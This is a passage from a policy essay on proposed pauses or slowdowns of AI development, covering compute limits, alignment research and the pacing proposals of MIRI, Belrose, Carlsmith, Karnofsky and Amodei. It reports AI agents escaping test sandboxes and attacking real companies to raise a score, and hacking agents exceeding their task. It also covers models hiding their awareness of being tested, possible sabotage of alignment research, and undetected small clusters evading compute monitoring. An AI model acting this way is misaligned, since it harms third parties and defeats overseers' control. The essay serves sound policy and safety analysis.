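bought at the start. MIRI's post uses a historical estimate of r = 3. On that figure, 10^24 FLOP would after one year buy what 3 × 10^24 bought in late 2025, and after two years what 9 × 10^24 bought.

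Three models that were near the frontier in 2025 would have exceeded the limit, though not by much. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24, and gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, about 5 × 10^24. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer who obeyed the limit could match the effective compute of DeepSeek-V3's training run after one year, and that of gpt-oss-120B after about a year and a half. A year has now passed without an agreement. A limit set slightly above these models in 2025 would by now allow noticeably better ones, so MIRI had good reason to propose a lower one.

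The size of the buffer depends heavily on r, and three may be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which appeared a month after the draft agreement, gives a best guess of 20, with a range from 2 to 200. At a factor of 20, a training run at the limit would achieve after one year what took 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, and after two years what took 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the largest training runs of 2025.

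Suppose governments wanted a limit that, two years later, would allow models as good as those from the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but no better. If progress were threefold a year, they would divide that figure by 9 and set the limit at about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than fifty times MIRI's figure. If progress were twentyfold a year, they would divide by 400 and set it at 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, close to MIRI's figure.

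This is only a rough guide, because the factor of 20 describes how quickly later developers catch up with a known capability, sometimes by learning from the outputs of stronger models. Still, the explanation for the low limit depends heavily on the rate of progress, which is uncertain. If progress is as fast as MIRI now believes, the limit is hardly cautious and would do little more than hold new models near the 2025 level. If the older estimate is right, the buffer explains only a small part of the gap, and the rest comes from caution about where the danger begins.

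### Avoiding accidents, and the case for a higher limit

MIRI did not want people to break the rules by mistake, or the rules to interfere with computing unrelated to AI. These concerns affect the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP more than the ban. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in about 730 days. Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the rated speed, and chips running at half that speed, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic.

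A hobbyist with a few gaming computers would not accidentally use half a million dollars' worth of chips for a week. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have appeared harmless so far. Anyone trying to reach the banned level on an undeclared cluster would have to run it for two years without interruption. MIRI calls this unprecedentedly long and thinks somebody might notice.

A hidden cluster would not need to be much bigger to make cheating practical. The run would take about four months on 100 H100s and less than two weeks on 1,000. A low limit on training therefore also requires a low limit on undeclared chips, but small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

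Ease of monitoring is therefore a reason to set the limit higher. As MIRI says, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000. If the ban began at 10^26, undeclared clusters could have 1,600 H100s instead of 16, and a cheat would still need two years to reach the limit. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, and says it gave this little weight. The difficulty seems a serious drawback of the low limit. Two governments that don't trust each other may prefer a higher limit if it is one they can check, because suspicion alone could end the agreement.

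### How the figure compares with other proposals and with existing laws

Before MIRI proposed its limit of 10^24 FLOP, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, suggested a ban above the same figure and regulation above 10^21 FLOP. The ban would have covered possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which millions of people were already using. Miotti expected better methods to reduce the compute needed to train dangerous systems, and wanted governments to review the threshold at least once a year. By that reasoning, the threshold should have come down. If methods improve threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 could achieve what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier, which makes MIRI's limit a good deal looser than Miotti's despite the identical number.

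Other proposals for international agreements set limits both lower and higher than this one. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals with first thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP and different consequences for crossing them. In one, by Tolga Bilge, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Aguirre proposed much higher caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a model. His training cap is above the largest runs of 2025, so it would have stopped the next advance without banning any model of the size companies were then building.

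| Proposal or law | Line in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | 10^21 | Regulation |
| Miotti's treaty | 10^24 | Ban on development, possession and use |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10^24 | Ban on new training |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Safety duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety duties |
| Aguirre's caps | 10^27 | Ban on training |

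Neither law in the table bans training runs because of their size. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a possible "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, test the models, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and disclose their energy use (Clark, 2024, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and requires the largest of these developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above the same threshold to the US government, but his successor revoked it.

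Their different purposes don't explain why MIRI's limit is lower than the thresholds in these laws. A ban burdens a developer much more than a duty to write reports, which would suggest a higher threshold for the ban, and proposals that contain both do put the ban higher. Miotti's ban starts at a thousand times the compute at which regulation starts, and MIRI's at a hundred times the compute at which monitoring starts. The fairer comparison is between the laws and MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22, which is a thousand times lower than the EU's figure and ten thousand times lower than California's. MIRI and the lawmakers evidently disagree about how small a model can be and still deserve attention.

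The practical difference will grow as more models cross the EU's line. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above it by the end of 2028. The EU's law would place duties on their developers, while MIRI's agreement would prohibit anyone from training such a model unless it qualified for an exemption.

### Objections to the figure, and MIRI's replies

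Readers of the LessWrong post quickly pointed out the gap between the proposed limit and existing law. One warned MIRI that policymakers might dismiss the limit as outside the range of acceptable policy, because regulators do not regard models of that size as "frontier" or as a systemic risk. The same reader suspected that lawmakers had based their own figures on political feasibility rather than an analysis of safety. The MIRI researcher who replied agreed and hoped that the post would provide that analysis.

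Neither of them offered evidence about how the lawmakers chose. MIRI's analysis gives good reasons to set the limit below the frontier, but the authors chose 10^24, a round number, by judgment rather than calculation. The same reasons would support 3 × 10^23 or 5 × 10^24 about equally well.

A stronger objection is that the limit would sacrifice much of what AI could offer. MIRI grants that too low a threshold would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". Existing models and the exemptions for fields such as medicine would preserve some of that value. But new general-purpose models have improved at research, programming and mathematics together, and an exemption for one application would not make up for losing such models.

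MIRI again answers that a limit that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. This is a fair point, but any lasting increase would need the consent of both the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues see it as a strength of their design that such changes are hard to make. A needlessly low limit could therefore stay in place for years.

The rule would also stop companies from training models weaker than ones that anybody can already download. Developers have passed 10^24 FLOP many times without causing a catastrophe, so it is not obvious what danger another such model would add. The reply is again that methods improve, so 10^25 FLOP, which gave a model weaker than GPT-4 in 2022, might give one in 2027 that surpasses everything before it. A higher limit for runs that used only old methods would block fewer harmless runs, but inspectors would have to recognise every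 new technique in a developer's code. The draft asks them to do this only for runs below 10^24 FLOP, where a missed technique would probably do less harm.

Other critics doubt that the limit is low enough, and MIRI does not claim to know that it is. It writes that by adopting 10^24 FLOP the world would be "taking a gamble" that nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods and data available when the agreement begins. The monitoring threshold adds a second gamble, because nobody would check which methods developers used in runs below 10^22 FLOP. The agreement would rely on illicit research not making even those small runs dangerous.

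One commenter on MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence. That is a ten-thousandth of the threshold for the proposed ban and a hundredth of the threshold for monitoring. A single H100 could finish a training run of that size in little more than a day. The commenter concluded that governments should plan on not having to enforce a limit that low, because enforcing it would be so impractical.

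Scher and colleagues accept that if methods kept improving at the historical rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would therefore restrict research into better methods as well as the size of training runs.

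## The case for continuing: understanding comes from building

A ban on research into better methods would also stop some AI safety work, because safety researchers learn much of what they know by training models and studying what goes wrong. Engineers seldom get a complicated system right the first time, so they build one version, find its faults and correct them in the next. If AI development works the same way, a halt would prevent researchers from gaining the understanding that its supporters want to wait for.

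### Belrose's argument from feedback

Six months after the open letter that asked for a pause at GPT-4's level, Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that researchers improve alignment by repeatedly evaluating what a model does, choosing a correction and applying it. A pause would break this loop, she said, by confining them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well". She counted users' success in tricking GPT-4 into harmful answers as a lack of robustness, not of alignment, since people can manipulate even a well-meaning human assistant.

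Belrose takes her historical evidence from the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, a period she calls the last "pause". Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks this did very little good and may have done harm, because it spread mistaken ideas that no experiment could correct. She notes that MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has admitted failure.

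She contrasted this with what researchers achieved once they had language models to train. They used post-training to turn hard-to-control text predictors into helpful assistants, and began using models to criticise other models' output. She expected a new pause to bring a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy, though she granted that some good work would still get done.

Belrose also had a technical reason for optimism about alignment. She calls neural networks "white boxes" because researchers can read and change every weight, which nobody can do with the connections in a brain. Training uses this access to adjust every weight directly and improve the model's score. Belrose infers that a model can hardly trick its training. Training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to kill people, because the plan would not help the model earn good ratings and training tends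 to favour the simplest solution that performs well.

This inference can fail because models with different aims can receive the same ratings. If a model behaved well only to get through training, its hidden aim would help produce the good behaviour. Full access to the weights helps only if someone can recognise such an aim in them.

Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps in capability, which would leave no time to evaluate a model and correct it. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, developers can use well-tested older models to help align the new one. She thought progress would be gradual by default, and that a pause could cause a jump when it ended because unused chips would have accumulated. She also expected a partial pause to push research towards less careful laboratories and countries, and feared that enforcing a global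 pause could lead to permanent tyranny.

### What three more years of building taught

Parts of the essay reflect the situation in 2023. Current proposals would not limit researchers to GPT-4, and it is now harder to argue that developers align their best models well. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the tools of a real attacker.

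AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute responded by suspending its riskiest hacking tests, tightening its controls on internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reassessing their design. By the start of October it could resume most of its testing. The loop Belrose described worked here, since testers found a fault in a real system and corrected the conditions that had allowed it to do harm. But some of the harm fell on the people the agents acted against, and the method depends on mistakes being small enough to recover from. Supporters of a pause doubt that mistakes will stay that small.

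Such incidents have changed the mood among researchers. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post by a supporter of a pause, reports that people who had sounded optimistic a few months earlier no longer did. But a conversation with another researcher left the post's author more wary of pausing.

Better evidence for Belrose's central claim comes from a method that Anthropic published in May 2026. As a language model works, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that carry information about what it is computing but that people can't read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training rewarded both copies when the rebuilt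 activation was close to the original, so the description had to carry real information about it.

Researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported the finding. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Researchers could not have made this discovery before GPT-3, because they needed a model able to suspect a test, and the method needs a model that can write a useful description. However, the descriptions are not fully trustworthy, since the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful explanation.

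Belrose was therefore right that access to a model's internals would yield powerful tools, but it has not led to a complete understanding. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, spent years trying to break models down into parts and explain how the parts together produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams worked at companies that were building frontier models throughout, so a shortage of capable models to study can't explain why they fell short of a complete understanding.

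Some researchers are much more hopeful. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the common view that a network's individual units, or neurons, mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, about 90% of the neuron roles he examined had one main job, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. An automated project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but points out that nobody knows whether such methods carry over to companies' private models, though some probably do. Even knowing every neuron's job might not be enough to predict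 what billions of them would do together.

Even if Cammarata is right, his results fit poorly with the claim that understanding comes from building stronger models. Much of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. People could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. When he retrained it with later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Engineers had developed those improvements to make networks learn better, so ordinary progress did help. But he did not need a frontier model, and researchers had missed something important in a small one for years.

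### Would a pause bring back the years before GPT-3?

Supporters of a pause reply that the comparison with the years before GPT-3 fails, because alignment researchers now have the capable models they lacked then. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, researchers could still question existing models, read their activations, look for hidden aims and test ways to monitor them.

They could also do a good deal of training. Suppose a researcher wants to implant a fault in a model of 100 billion weights, or to train one out, using a billion tokens of text. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, the experiment takes

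6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

That is 0.6% of the post-training limit in MIRI's draft, and well below the level at which developers would need approval. The natural-language method also worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, so a halt at today's level would still leave researchers plenty of models to improve it with.

The earlier period is a poor test for another reason. Very few people worked on alignment before 2020, and many of them chose theory because they thought it was the most promising approach. A small field with few usable models might have made little progress whatever the rules were. The field is now larger and mostly experimental, and it has years of work left to do on existing models.

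A pause could still slow alignment research. Belrose considers alignment and capability almost inseparable. Rewarding models for answers that people prefer made them better behaved, but also much more useful. Under a ban on research that advances frontier AI, officials would have to decide whether the next such method was allowed. Belrose expected safety researchers to need government approval, which would delay their work as drug regulation delays medical research. Scher and colleagues want to keep the restrictions narrow but accept that these may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The delay to safety research may be a more serious problem than a shortage of models, depending on how governments write and apply the rule.

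### What only the next model could teach

Researchers cannot establish whether a safety method will work on more capable models by studying only existing ones. They often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so such monitoring misses more of what it does. Researchers might have predicted the direction of this change by studying earlier models, but they had to train the new one to find out how large the change was. The same is probably true of behaviour that requires abilities no model has yet.

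Learning by building is a real advantage of continuing, but some of the knowledge concerns problems that would not exist if nobody had trained the new model. Once that model exists, researchers have to understand it in addition to its predecessors. Belrose therefore needs to show both that people learn faster while they build and that they learn fast enough to keep up with what they are building.

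Suppose, for illustration, that researchers' understanding of AI could be scored, and that the score rose by 3 points a year while companies built new models and by 1 point a year during a pause. Suppose also that the score needed to keep the newest models safe rose by r points a year while building continued and stayed the same during a pause. Building would then close the gap between the two scores by 3 − r points a year, and a pause would close it by 1. Continuing would be better only if r were below 2. If r were above 3, the gap would grow every year that building continued, even though researchers were learning three times as fast as they would during a pause.

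Nobody can measure these quantities, but reports from late 2026 suggest that understanding is not keeping up. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from AISI's tests that many of the properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge during development, before a model reaches the public. Opponents of a pause could rightly answer that researchers noticed all this only because they had new models to test. But noticing a problem is only the start of Belrose's loop, and researchers must also correct it before a later model makes it worse.

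Someone must eventually train a stronger model to learn what it is like, and a pause only postpones that. Supporters of a pause would train that model later, with better tools and after more study of existing models. People who would rather train it now need a reason to think that understanding will catch up while capabilities continue to grow. One such reason is that AI may do the research itself.

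### Handing alignment research to AI

Belrose expected developers to use tested models to help align their successors. A more ambitious plan is to have AI do most of the alignment research. OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had this aim, and it is a main focus of Anthropic's alignment researchers. Scher and colleagues note that the companies have not published detailed plans.

A developer would train a model about as good at research as a skilled person, test it, and limit what it could access. Many copies would then propose alignment methods, write the code, run the experiments and look for errors in one another's results, while people checked the most important work. The developer would use the methods that survived this checking to train a somewhat stronger model, check it, and give it the next round of research.

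The plan is attractive because AI could do so much research. By the rule of thumb of 2 FLOP per weight per token, a model of 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, so an H100 running at a tenth of its rated speed would produce 500 tokens a second. If each AI working as a researcher needed 50 tokens a second, 10,000 chips could run 100,000 of them, which would do more than 8,000 researcher-years of work each month. This estimate is optimistic, because experiments need chips too and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But if even a small part of that work were useful, a pause of months might achieve what MIRI thinks could take decades. The plan also doesn't necessarily conflict with a halt, since people could still set existing models to work on alignment as far as the restrictions on research allowed.

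AI already does some safety work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents given a new method did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded that the company had met, almost three months early, its goal of building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The system had to match or exceed everything found by the hundreds of people who look for such weaknesses in return for rewards.

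In both cases, people could check the result. They could see whether an attack got past a safeguard, and the researchers knew what was wrong with the model they had misaligned. Most alignment work can't be checked this way, because no experiment on a weak model can confirm that a method will work on a superintelligence. Models' poor results in METR's tests of judgment suggest that they are not yet ready for the work that is harder to check.

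Scher and colleagues make two objections to the plan. The problems of aligning a superintelligence look hard, so the first AI systems able to do research may not solve them quickly. Stronger systems would have a better chance, but building them adds to the risk the research is meant to remove. The plan therefore needs systems capable enough to solve alignment but weak enough to be safe, and nobody has shown that such a level of ability exists. METR's coding results make it more likely that AI could do the engineering part of the research, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could come up with the ideas.

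MIRI's other objection is that the AIs doing the research may themselves be misaligned. Developers would need AIs that either want to solve the alignment problem or do useful work under supervision even if unwilling. Researchers on "AI control" study the second option, for example by having trusted models check the output of more capable ones. Scher and colleagues find both conditions unlikely on the face of it and think it would be hard to justify confidence in either. A misaligned system could produce alignment research with a subtle flaw, and people who needed its help might not recognise the flaw.

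Mistakes could also accumulate as each model helped to align the next. If each step had an independent 95% chance of preserving the intended aims, the chance that ten steps in a row would preserve them would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. Later models might instead find and fix the mistakes of earlier ones, as supporters of the plan hope. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if companies acted with much more caution than they do today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. The possibility that it would work seems a better reason to leave the length of a pause open than to assume that a long one won't be necessary.

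### Resilience instead of a halt

The arguments so far assume that people must understand a powerful AI system before they can live with it safely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more trust in the protections around it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and people to stay in control of important decisions. A system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gave it major ones. They see deception by a model as an engineering problem for developers to keep working on.

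Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They would give little weight to the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues appeal to. They think governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

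Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it wherever it arises. They want to protect institutions such as the free press and build up both expertise in government and research on risks. They also want early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known dangers. All of these would be useful whether AI turned out to be ordinary or catastrophic, and a government could adopt them with or without a pause. More controversially, they favour competition and the open release of models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend it only cautiously and for now.

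They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. Dependence on a few models also creates single points of failure, much as worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. A global halt differs in that it would deny the next model to everyone instead of reserving it for a few companies. But it would also be a single point of failure, because a society that relied on it might neglect its other defences.

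MIRI replies that this approach, which has worked for most dangerous technologies, would not be enough for superintelligence. Some technologies favour the attacker because an attack is cheap and a defence is impractical, and biological weapons may be among them. Even a defence that eventually works may come too late. Engineers could perhaps secure all critical computer systems eventually, but AI able to attack them would probably arrive before AI had finished securing them. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. Scher and colleagues think at least one catastrophic technology of this sort is overwhelmingly likely.

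The two sides are closer on the timing of defence than this suggests. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might do so again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But they point out that software that finds security flaws far faster than any person has been free for years and became mainly a tool for defenders. They also argue that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a biological weapon. Governments can intervene on each of these now, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

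These are good reasons to expect that society could cope with many kinds of misuse, because the victims would usually survive to improve their defences. They are less reassuring about a first attack that killed millions, or a superintelligence that people could not switch off. On superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their view that people will stay in control. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they may later stop resembling those of earlier technologies. It still accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, because a country that slowed its defences while its adversaries improved their attacks would be in more danger.

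A pause that everyone observed would help with the timing problem MIRI raises, since defenders could use existing models to secure hospitals and power grids while attackers waited for better ones. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions could gain more than a few months, and would put the effort into defences instead. But they admit that governments have so far invested little in them. The US federal government has not yet taken concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. If it chose resilience over a pause today, it would still have to build most of the defences while the models kept improving.

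## The case for slowing down, or stopping only at a warning sign

Many people who think AI companies may one day have to stop training still think stopping now would be a mistake. Some want developers to continue until a test or an incident shows that a model is dangerous. Others want the whole industry to advance more slowly from today. Either policy would let researchers study stronger models, but both work only if companies actually stop or slow down when they are supposed to.

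### Continuing until a model shows danger

A conditional pause needs a trigger and an agreed response. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls the trigger a "tripwire capability" and gives the example of a model that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Such a model would need stronger protections, and under a conditional pause its developer would stop until they were in place. The protections must cover theft as well as misuse, because anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

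*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) extends the idea to the whole industry. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops certain research and tells the other developers, who stop related work too. They then analyse the danger, put precautions in place and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Much of the case for a conditional pause dates from 2023, when its supporters were responding to calls for a halt at GPT-4. They argued that a later pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study. It might also last longer, because the public and governments would by then have clearer evidence of danger and be more willing to act. In the meantime, people would learn to deal with misuse while it was still on a small scale. A conditional pause is also easier to agree on, because nobody has to give up anything they are already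 doing and almost everyone accepts that a company shouldn't build a system that looks very dangerous.

Supporters of a conditional pause conceded that an immediate halt is simpler to explain and harder to get round. They also accepted that a conditional pause might come too late, so they proposed a low trigger. One version would have stopped a developer once its model could reliably do most of the steps needed to copy itself to new machines and keep running there. But a trigger low enough to be safe might require a halt almost at once.

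### How a partial pause could make things worse

Some people favour a conditional pause only as a second best. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, wrote that if everyone shared his views the world would pause immediately. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built transformative AI soon and on roughly their current path. His ideal pause would have covered large training runs, work on better methods and the production of AI chips. It would have ended when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk, and begun again before the risk rose. He thought this cycle might reasonably last for decades.

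Karnofsky feared that campaigning for such a pause would produce a "partial pause" instead. Some countries might stop while others carried on, and researchers would move to where the work was legal. Governments might ban large training runs but allow better methods, more chips and further training of existing models. Progress would then be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. If the rules had enough loopholes, following their intent would be voluntary, and cautious people might stop while those least worried about the risks continued.

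Karnofsky gave two examples. He thought a US law against training runs larger than those of the time would probably do good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put a limit on the risks. He thought this would be true even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had joined. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and there was a good chance that the next president would cancel it. Neither measure would have slowed progress in chips or methods. They differed mainly in how long each was likely to last and how seriously the rest of the world would take it. He had little confidence in either judgment.

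Karnofsky therefore put his effort into responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stop, or to add protections, when its models reach stated levels of ability. He argued that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could all support these policies, and that someone who agrees that certain conditions justify a pause can still think that others do too. He also thought that company policies would not be enough and that regulation should end up stricter. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

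*RSPs are pauses done right*, another defence of these policies from the same period, argued that voluntary promises could lead to law. It said that once most companies had committed to safety standards and only a few were pressing on without them, governments would face a simple problem of a kind they are good at solving. This argument depends on companies keeping their promises until governments act.

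### Building the brakes

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop. He argues that safe development depends on learning to make each new level of AI safe, judging how dangerous it is, and being able to hold development back when safety requires it. He thinks the case for building this third ability, which he calls "building the brakes", is quite strong, because a society without it has no plan for surviving if alignment turns out to need more time than the race allows.

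A company acting alone can use its lead to slow down, but only until its rivals catch up. If it drops out of the race, the other companies can still create the same danger. So Carlsmith concentrates on collective restraint. He is fairly pessimistic about achieving it even within one country, and more so between rival ones. He would ban developers from starting the next stage of risky development until a neutral body had certified that they met clear safety standards. Like Karnofsky, he prefers checks repeated at each new level of ability to a single pause followed by an unrestricted race.

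His essay also gives a rough way to decide how long a delay is worthwhile. Each year without safe superintelligence, people die whom it might have saved, and some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, might end civilisation first. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile when that year's safety research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than these amounts.

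If the chance of catastrophe were 20% and a year's research could bring it down to 18%, the gain of two percentage points would outweigh the harm of a year's delay, both to people now alive and to civilisation as a whole. If the chance were only 1% and a year's research removed a tenth of it, the gain would be 0.1 points, which is too little to justify the delay for people now alive and only just enough for civilisation as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people now alive, puts their risk of death at 2.5% a year, which would make even the two-point gain too small. Carlsmith thinks that figure is too high and that ignoring future generations is a serious mistake. He expects a delay of at least a few years to be justified, and perhaps a much longer one.

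The calculation is hard to apply because nobody can measure how fast research reduces the risk, but it is still relevant to when a pause should end. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would require something like a formal proof of safety, or near-complete agreement among experts, before lifting a pause. If the pause is reducing the risk only very slowly, waiting for certainty could do more harm than good.

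Carlsmith also describes ways restraint could do net harm even if the danger from AI is real. An international system strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might concentrate power in one country or coalition, especially if it merged all frontier work into a single project. Restraint might also cost democracies their lead over authoritarian states. Clumsy restrictions could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith still supports serious work on restraint, but he rejects the view, which he attributes to some advocates of a halt, that people worried about AI should give up technical alignment work and campaign only for a ban.

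### The employees' statement

In July 2026 people inside the companies also asked for ways to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, and by September there were 1,386.

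They included Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that industry and governments "may need the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down by itself, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment and called for coordination to slow the race. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse", which was also Karnofsky's worry.

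### Why Amodei wants pacing and not a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was a serious incident at OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had broken out of a sealed-off test, got onto the internet and attacked other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a hacking test. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

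He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to what its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Model training would continue throughout, but companies would have to take enough time to align and protect their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

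Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karnofsky, by contrast, wrote in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of the day. The two would probably agree about current models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

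That is also a reason to pause, because researchers could study the same models during a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives other reasons for rejecting a halt. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely if they make the right choices. The first reason depends on what China would do during a pause. The second counts against a long halt much more than a short one. The third assumes that companies will know in time which choices are right, which people who want a halt doubt.

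### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

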